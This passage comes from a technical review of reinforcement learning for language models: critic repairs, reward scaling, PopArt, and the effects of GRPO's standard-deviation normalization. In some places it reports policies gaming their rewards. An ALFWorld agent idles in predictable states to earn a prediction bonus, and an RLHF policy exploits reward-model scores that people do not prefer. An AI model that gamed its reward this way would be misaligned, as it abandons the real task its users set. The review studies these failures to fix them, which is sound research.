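| Two new continuations | 0.133 | 0.160 | 0.188 |

Hista estimated value about as accurately as two new continuations would, without generating any. The policy improved less. Adding Hista to DAPO raised average mathematics accuracy by 0.5 to 1.6 points on five Qwen2.5 base models, but lowered it by 0.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B. TPPO improved direction accuracy slightly and the policy much more, so accuracy on one measure of value is a poor guide to how much the policy will improve.

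In games, a random player can replace the model in playing out continuations, which is much faster. In *ProAct*, a 4-billion-parameter model needed 3 to 6 seconds for a single turn, while a random player could finish more than 1,000 games of 2048 from a given position in under 3 seconds. Yu and colleagues used the random player's average reward to estimate values and found that this improved both PPO and GRPO. The estimates are biased, since a skilled player can rescue positions that a random one would lose. The method also needs a fast simulator that can restart from any position.

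The methods add different kinds of work:

| Method | Separate critic | Extra generated text | Other added work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No | None beyond the group | Waiting for each group's slowest response |
| VC-PPO and VAPO | Yes | Responses for 50 to 100 critic pretraining steps | None beyond PPO |
| SP3O | Yes | None beyond PPO | None; fewer tokens enter the critic's loss |
| TPPO | Yes | None | A running sum |
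| Privileged critic | Yes | None | Longer inputs for the critic |
| TETHER | Yes | None beyond the group | Fitting one number per batch |
| VinePPO | No | Several continuations per step | None |
| Numca | No | None beyond the group | A lookup table |
| Hista | No | None beyond the group | Comparing internal states |

### A critic for agents that operate phones

In tasks with many turns, a bad initial critic can ruin the policy before it learns anything. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on eight tasks in phone apps. The return was between 0 and 1, but a critic with a random output layer could predict values outside that range, and the policy collapsed immediately.

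Training the critic for a while before changing the policy prevented the collapse. Setting the critic's initial output bias to 0.1, without random variation, also prevented it. This change was much simpler and let the policy start learning immediately. A constant prediction is harmless because, with $\gamma = 1$, the differences between successive predictions are zero. Only the real reward produces a prediction error, so success gets a positive advantage and failure a negative one.

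Beechey and colleagues also examined episodes cut short by events such as system crashes. Control RL usually uses the critic's prediction as the value of the unfinished part. Setting this value to zero led to faster learning and a higher final success rate. Zero is too pessimistic for an agent that was about to succeed, but they suggest that a predictable error can do less harm than an unreliable prediction. Both results come from learning curves on eight tasks, so the size of the benefit on other tasks is uncertain.

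### Which remedies from control carried over

Some remedies carried over to language models with little change. Robotics researchers training policies in simulation had already given the critic information hidden from the policy, and privileged value functions do the same for text. GAE is still used, but with a $\lambda$ much closer to 1 for long responses and often a separate $\lambda$ for the critic.

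Classification losses have also helped. Wang and colleagues cite control research in which predicting categories of return worked better than regression, and a recent method that applies this to PPO critics for language models. In their own test, changing an ordinary critic's loss to binary cross-entropy improved the policy's accuracy but did not help the critic track the direction of changes in value. Adding TPPO's running sum helped further with the classification loss, but training deteriorated early when they combined it with squared error.

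None of the language-model studies discussed here tests twin critics (the TD3 remedy of using the lower of two predictions) or a target network (a slowly changing copy of the critic that supplies its training targets). Both may help less with PPO. Twin critics correct an overestimation that comes mainly from taking a maximum over predicted values, which PPO doesn't do. PPO also calculates its targets before each round of updates, using the critic's weights at that point, and at $\lambda = 1$ the targets contain no predictions. Either remedy might still help when $\lambda$ is lower.

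### Critics and group averages on equal terms

The fairest available comparisons use the same model and training problems for every method. The first row below shows AIME accuracy, and the others show averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Repair and model | PPO (%) | GRPO (%) | Repaired critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC-PPO, Qwen2.5-32B | 5.6 | 35.8 | 41.9 |
| SP3O, Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
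| SP3O, Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| TPPO, Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.6 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| TPPO, Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.5 | 38.5 | 45.9 |

In the four Qwen3 comparisons, an ordinary critic did about as well as GRPO. This supports leaving the critic out, since it requires a second network and brings no clear gain. But the repaired critics beat GRPO by 2.6 to 7.4 points in all five comparisons, so the weakness lies in how developers usually train critics, not in using one.

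However, none of these studies shows that the methods used equal compute. Venkatraman and colleagues say they matched the number of responses but not the compute used by the critic. GRPO has no critic, so it could use the saved compute to generate more responses, though the benefit shrinks as groups get larger. Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that going from 8 to 16 responses per prompt lowers the standard error of the baseline from 0.19 to at most 0.13 on a problem the model solves half the time. The researchers who proposed each repair also ran the comparison, and may have tuned their own method more carefully.

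Comparing scores across studies would be misleading. Qwen3-8B-Base scored about 23 percent before training in both the SP3O and TPPO experiments, but plain PPO raised it to 48.5 percent in one and 37.5 percent in the other. The experiments used different training problems and settings, and the 11-point difference in their PPO scores is larger than the gain from either repair.

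## How the size of the reward affects training

Algorithms compute advantages from rewards, using either a critic or a group average, so the size of the reward affects every update unless the algorithm corrects for it. Without that correction, multiplying all rewards by 10 can change which policy training finds, or whether training works at all.

### Why reward size matters in control tasks

Atari games score points on very different scales. A point in Pong is worth 1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. A critic trained on raw scores has to predict small values in one game and large ones in another, often with the same learning rate.

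Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, worked out what this does to the gradients. A value network usually ends in a linear layer:

$$V(s) = W h(s) + b$$

Here $h(s)$ is the output of the lower layers, and $W$ and $b$ are the last layer's weights and constant. With plain gradient descent on the squared error, the update to $W$ is proportional to the error, and the update to the lower layers is proportional to the error times $W$. The errors and the weights needed to fit the targets grow in proportion to the targets. Doubling the rewards therefore doubles the updates to the last layer but quadruples those to the lower layers. Rewards 10 times as large make the lower-layer updates 100 times as large, and a single step of that size can wreck the network.

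Reward size also sets the balance between the reward and any other term in the objective, so it changes even the best policy. In the two-button game with average rewards of 1 and 2 and an entropy coefficient of 0.5, the best policy presses the better button 88 percent of the time. With the same coefficient, that drops to 55 percent if the rewards shrink to 0.1 and 0.2. If they grow to 10 and 20, the best policy almost never presses the worse button.

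Experiments on robots have produced conflicting results about how much this matters in practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues multiplied all rewards by a constant before training deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a control algorithm that trains its policy to maximize a critic's predictions. DDPG failed to learn the HalfCheetah robot task when the constant was below 0.01. The effect of rescaling was often large but inconsistent across tasks, and it changed when they added layer normalization to the network. But *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) found that rescaling the rewards did not improve DDPG on HalfCheetah or on Hopper, a one-legged robot.

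*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports a more extreme effect on Catch, a small game. A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm, scored 0.993 with the original rewards. When the rewards were 1,000 times as large, it scored 0.002, about the same as random play.

### Clipping rewards and normalizing targets

Deep Q-learning handled the range of Atari scores by clipping every reward to between −1 and 1. This keeps the gradients manageable but changes the task. Suppose Ms. Pac-Man can either eat a ghost worth 1,600 points or collect three items worth 10 points each. After clipping, the ghost is worth 1 and the three items are worth 3 in total, so the agent learns to collect the items instead of eating the ghost. It maximizes how often it gets rewards, whatever their size. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that this happens to suit the design of many Atari games, and van Hasselt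 and colleagues warn that it does not generalize to other domains.

PopArt instead leaves the rewards unchanged and normalizes the critic's targets. It keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the targets, and trains the critic to predict $(y-\mu)/\sigma$ instead of the raw target $y$. To recover a value in the original units, it multiplies the critic's output by $\sigma$ and adds $\mu$.

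Updating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ would normally change all of the critic's predictions at once. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the last layer at the same time:

$$W_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\,W, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}$$

For example, if the network outputs 3 while $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, the predicted value is 3. If the statistics then change to $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 10$, the adjusted layer outputs 0.1, and the prediction is still $10 \times 0.1 + 2 = 3$. The running statistics also limit the damage from a sudden huge reward. If each new target has a weight of 0.0001 in the averages, no normalized target can exceed 100 in absolute value.

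*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained one agent on 57 Atari games at once, a setting in which games with large scores can influence training much more than the others. With PopArt, the agent's median score was 110 percent of human performance with clipped rewards and 101 percent with raw ones. Without PopArt, the median was about 60 percent with clipped rewards and close to zero with raw ones.

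PopArt solves only part of the problem. On Catch, it raised the score from 0.002 to 0.996 when rewards were multiplied by a thousand, but when they were divided by a thousand, A2C failed with or without it. Atari researchers later switched to compressing large targets with a squashing function, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

### What the Adam optimizer cancels

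Adam removes part of this sensitivity because it divides each gradient by its typical recent size. This cancels a scaling factor only if the factor multiplies the whole loss and stays constant. If the factor changes from one step to the next, Adam's running averages of past gradients lag behind it. Many trainers also cap the size of the gradient before passing it to Adam, and larger rewards make the cap apply more often.

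Adam controls the length of a step but not its direction, so it does not cancel a change in the relative influence of two prompts. Suppose one prompt's gradient pushes a parameter up by 1 and another's pushes it down by 2, for a total of −1. If the first prompt's rewards become 10 times as large, the total becomes +8 and the parameter moves the other way. Adam also does not cancel a change in the relative strength of a KL penalty, which becomes 10 times weaker relative to the reward if the rewards grow tenfold and the coefficient $\beta$ stays the same.

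A critic is still sensitive to reward size under Adam. If rewards are 10 times larger, the critic's predictions have to move 10 times as far, but Adam's updates are no larger than before. GRPO avoids this problem because it has no critic.

### From reward size to reward spread

GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies both the differences from the mean and the standard deviation by 10, so the advantages do not change at all. With rewards of 0 and 1, they depend only on how many responses in the group are correct:

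| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

Now suppose all eight answers to 17 × 24 are wrong, but four of them earn a bonus of 0.01 for correct formatting. The mean reward is 0.005 and the standard deviation is also 0.005, so the advantages are again +1 and −1. The update pushes toward good formatting as strongly as it would push toward correctness if four of the eight answers were correct.

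However, if one of the eight answers is correct, the standard deviation is about 0.33, and the same bonus changes an advantage by only 0.03. The effect of a fixed bonus thus varies by a factor of about 66 from one group to another. Training now depends on the spread of the rewards within each group and no longer on their size.

The spread of rewards within a group also affects the KL penalty that some GRPO recipes add to the loss. Dividing a group's rewards by their standard deviation $\sigma$ has the same effect on the balance between reward and penalty as multiplying the penalty coefficient $\beta$ by $\sigma$. With $\beta = 0.04$, the effective coefficient is 0.02 for a prompt with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 0.004 for one with a standard deviation of 0.1. The policy can therefore drift furthest from the reference model on prompts where its responses hardly differ in reward.

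### Extra weight for very easy and very hard problems

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards in GRPO gives more weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. Zichen Liu and colleagues called this difficulty bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) and proposed Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO without this division.

The bias changes what GRPO maximizes. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, the standard deviation of the reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With many responses per prompt, the average update is then

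$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right)$$

so GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of average accuracy. Raising the success rate on one problem from 1 to 11 percent adds 0.48 to this objective, while raising it from 45 to 55 percent adds 0.20. The two improvements are worth the same in accuracy, but GRPO values the first 2.4 times as much.

The effect is modest in small groups. With eight responses, a group with one correct answer gets at most 1.5 times the weight of an evenly split group. With 64 responses, as in *DeepSeekMath*, such a group gets 4 times the weight of an evenly split one.

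Without the division, problems still don't contribute equally to training, because the gradient shrinks in proportion to $p(1-p)$, as in the two-button game. The gradient for a problem with a 5 percent success rate is then 19 percent as large as for one with a 50 percent success rate. With the division, it is 44 percent as large. Difficulty bias therefore partly offsets the policy's tendency to learn slowly when success rates are near 0 or 100 percent, and experiments are needed to determine whether it helps or hurts.

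### Overconfidence about random outcomes

The division is clearly harmful when the correct answer is partly random. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. This reward is highest on average when the prediction equals the true probability.

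Suppose an outcome happens 80 percent of the time, and half of a group's responses predict 75 percent while the other half predict 85. The two predictions are about equally good.

| | If it happens (80% of the time) | If it does not (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of predicting 85%, no division | +0.063 | −0.255 | −0.001 |
| Advantage of predicting 85%, with division | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

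Without the division, the rare but larger penalty balances the frequent small gains. The division makes the penalty and the gains the same size, so only their frequency matters, and training favors the higher prediction. The same would happen between 98 and 99 percent, so the model keeps moving toward certainty.

In an experiment with 20 categories of simulated questions, GRPO ended up at the most extreme predictions available, 1 or 99 percent. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when Bereket and Leskovec removed only the division by the group's standard deviation. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. The gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. PPO and RLOO, which don't use this division, had gaps of 0.038 and 0.040.

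The overconfidence hardly showed in the accuracy of GRPO's yes-or-no predictions on the gene task, which was 67 percent with the division and 68 percent without it. This cause of overconfidence is separate from entropy collapse and does not arise in arithmetic, where the correct answer to a problem never changes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) also dropped the division when training models to report their confidence, and found that this worked better.

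### Amplified noise from reward models

A learned reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, even when they are equally good. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, treat each score as the response's true quality plus random noise. If quality varies with a standard deviation of $s$ within a group and the noise has a standard deviation of $\tau$, GRPO divides by about

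$$\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}$$

Suppose the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of two prompts. Responses to the first prompt differ widely in quality, with $s = 1$. Responses to the second are nearly equal in quality, with $s = 0.05$, so noise accounts for 80 percent of the variance in their scores. Without the division, advantages on the first prompt are about nine times as large as those on the second, so the second has little influence on training. With the division, advantages on both prompts have the same typical size.

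Tianjian Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts with scores from a reward model. Removing the division raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7 to 52.6 percent. On the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard, another test judged by a language model, the win rate rose from 61.1 to 68.1 percent.

They also tested their own method, which multiplies the quality score by a measure of how different a response is from the rest of its group. With this method, removing the division raised the average number of distinct answers from 3.35 to 5.49 but lowered the creative-writing win rate by 0.9 points. Removing it made little difference on mathematics problems with rewards of 0 and 1. This fits their explanation, because a program that checks answers adds almost no noise.

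### Small bonuses when every attempt fails

The formatting example has a more serious counterpart in agents that act over many steps. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. Success earned 10 points and failure 0. To provide more frequent feedback, he added a small reward at each step for improving at predicting what the agent would see next:

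$$r_t = \lambda\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

Here $\Phi_t$ is the accuracy of the prediction at step $t$, between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ was 0.1. The intermediate terms cancel when added up, so the bonus could change an episode's total reward by at most 0.1, or 1 percent of the reward for success.

With GRPO's division in place, success with this bonus fell to about 1 percent in the main run with a 4-billion-parameter model, while ordinary GRPO reached 49.5 percent. The agent learned to stay in situations it could predict perfectly until time ran out, instead of completing its tasks.

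When all attempts in a group fail, the bonus can supply most of the variation in reward. If $s_i$ is the bonus before multiplication by $\lambda$, the advantage is then

$$\frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda \bar s}{\lambda\,\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

and $\lambda$ cancels out. Making the bonus smaller should not help, and it did not. Training collapsed with $\lambda$ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the largest advantages were similar in all three cases, between 7 and 9. They could grow this large because the software normalized up to 200 individual steps together instead of four whole episodes.

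The agent initially solved some tasks, so the collapse also required a feedback loop. As the agent spent more time in predictable situations, more groups failed completely, which gave the bonus even more influence.

Wang then changed one component at a time:

| Change to the collapsing setup | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| Ignore groups in which every attempt fails | 39.6 |
| Replace the prediction bonus with random rewards of equal spread | 23.4 |
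| Remove the division | 51.6 |
| Remove both the bonus and the division | 52.6 |

Removing the division was enough to prevent the collapse, which is strong evidence that the division was a necessary cause. The random rewards also did harm, but the agent could not learn to earn them, so it never got stuck at zero. The last two rows are too close to show whether the bonus helped or hurt without the division.

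Many of these runs used a single random seed, so differences of a few points mean little. But the gap between 1 and 50 percent is far too large to be explained by the choice of seed, and all 11 runs that kept both the bonus and the division collapsed. The timing of the fix also mattered. When Wang removed the division 70 steps after one model had stopped succeeding, the model never recovered, because an agent that always fails gets no reward to learn from.

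### The case for dividing

GRPO has worked well for mathematics, which suggests that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards also has benefits. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that the division adapts the size of each update to the problem. Where the expected reward curves sharply, the gradient is reliable only over a short distance, so the steps should be small. For a simplified policy, they proved that the curvature for each prompt is at most proportional to the variance of its rewards, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. The curvature can therefore be greatest for problems the model solves half the time, and the division gives these problems the smallest step relative to their gradient.

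They also proved that the division tightens the bound on how quickly training converges if the average standard deviation of the rewards stays below 0.4. If the model solved every problem half the time, the standard deviation would be 0.5 and the condition would fail. In real training, many problems are nearly always or never solved, and the average they measured was well below 0.4. The proof assumes that gradients are exact and that learning one prompt does not affect another. The second assumption was roughly true at the start of training but became less accurate later.

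The experiment compared three ways of scaling the reward after subtracting the prompt's average: dividing by each prompt's standard deviation, dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch, and not dividing at all. The first three columns show results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the last shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own training problems.

| Final accuracy (%) | GSM8K, easier | GSM8K, harder | MATH level 2 | MATH, 7B |
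|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by prompt | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 | 85.9 |
| Divide by batch | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 | 85.4 |
| No division | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 | 86.1 |

With the smaller model, dividing by prompt was best on every test, averaged over three seeds, even though all methods used the learning rate that worked best without division. With the larger model, the differences were within the variation between seeds. That model had solved 68 percent of the problems before training, and the few that still gave mixed results had similar success rates, so the division hardly changed their relative weights.

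Ge and colleagues also propose a version that removes difficulty bias on average. It chooses prompts with a probability proportional to their standard deviation, then divides by that standard deviation as usual. A prompt with twice the standard deviation appears twice as often but counts half as much, so the average update again points toward higher average accuracy. On the 7B model, this version scored 87.1 percent. Part of its advantage probably comes from skipping problems the model always solves, from which it learns nothing.

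### When the whole batch looks alike

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested the same choices on Qwen3 models with easy and hard mathematics problems. To isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, they used the whole batch for the average reward as well. On easy data, nearly all answers soon became correct, so the standard deviation of the rewards became very small. If 99 percent of the answers in a batch are correct, dividing by it gives a wrong answer an advantage of about −10. Without the division, training was more stable and the models were more accurate. On hard data, where rewards stayed varied, the division made little difference.

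Their most reliable combination subtracted the prompt's average reward but divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Dividing by the same number for every prompt leaves the prompts' relative weights unchanged, which avoids difficulty bias within the batch. This method would also weaken the effect of the formatting bonus from the earlier example. If the batch's standard deviation is 0.4, a bonus of 0.01 in a group of wrong answers gives advantages of only about ±0.01. This doesn't work if almost every answer in the batch is wrong, because the bonus then determines the batch's standard deviation too.

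These results seem to conflict with those of Ge and colleagues, who found dividing by prompt better than dividing by batch. The studies used different models and training problems, and Ge and colleagues saw this advantage only while success rates varied widely between prompts. Zihe Liu and colleagues combined their preferred division with a loss that weights all tokens equally, and the combination outperformed GRPO and DAPO on base models. That comparison changes more than one component, so it doesn't show which division is better.

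### Scaling and clipping rewards in RLHF

When PPO is used with a reward model, the problem is closer to the one in Atari, since the reward model's scores have no natural unit. Experiments on the 7-billion-parameter Chinese dialogue model discussed earlier tested several control techniques.

Dividing the rewards by a running standard deviation made almost no difference. With or without it, the policy found response patterns that earned unusually high scores but that people did not prefer. Adam may explain part of this result, because it already cancels a nearly constant factor multiplying the gradient.

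Clipping had more effect. The researchers subtracted the mean reward, divided by the standard deviation and then limited the result:

$$\tilde r = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{r-\bar r}{\sigma},\,-\delta,\,\delta\right)$$

With $\delta = 0.3$, a response that scores one standard deviation above average and one that scores four above both earn at most 0.3. The policy therefore gets no extra reward for extreme scores, where the reward model is most likely to be wrong. Clipping changes the objective, as it does in Atari, but the information lost here may be mostly error.

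Tight clipping stabilized training for a while, but the warning signs kept growing, which suggested that the policy would still fail in a longer run. Looser clipping raised rewards but did not necessarily improve the responses. The researchers recommended loose clipping with a KL penalty, which they found critical for long training. Their final recipe normalized rewards using their historical mean and variance, so a prompt with nearly equal responses did not get the extra weight that GRPO gives it.

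### Matching the normalization to the rewards

The best choice depends mainly on what makes rewards differ within a group:

| Rewards | Suitable normalization |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 from a reliable checker, with problems of varied difficulty | Divide by the prompt's or the batch's standard deviation |
| 0 or 1, with nearly every problem solved | Subtract the prompt's average without dividing, and skip solved problems |
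| Predictions of random outcomes | Subtract the prompt's average without dividing |
| Scores from a noisy reward model | No division by prompt; with PPO, running statistics, loose clipping and a KL penalty |
| Rare successes plus small bonuses | Subtract the prompt's average without dividing |

To address the last case, Wang normalized each kind of reward separately and then limited the contribution of the prediction bonus. The policy did not collapse, but it performed worse than ordinary GRPO because the bonus still went through the same division before the limit applied.

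Training on several tasks at once raises a different problem, because their rewards may have different scales. A model may learn mathematics with rewards of 0 and 1 alongside writing with scores from −5 to 5. If the rewards aren't divided by their standard deviation, writing would dominate the updates simply because its scores are on a larger scale, much as high-scoring games do in Atari. PopArt's multi-task version keeps separate running statistics for each game. Language model training could similarly use one slowly changing standard deviation per task, which would put the tasks on a common scale without magnifying a tiny difference between the rewards for eight responses to a single prompt.
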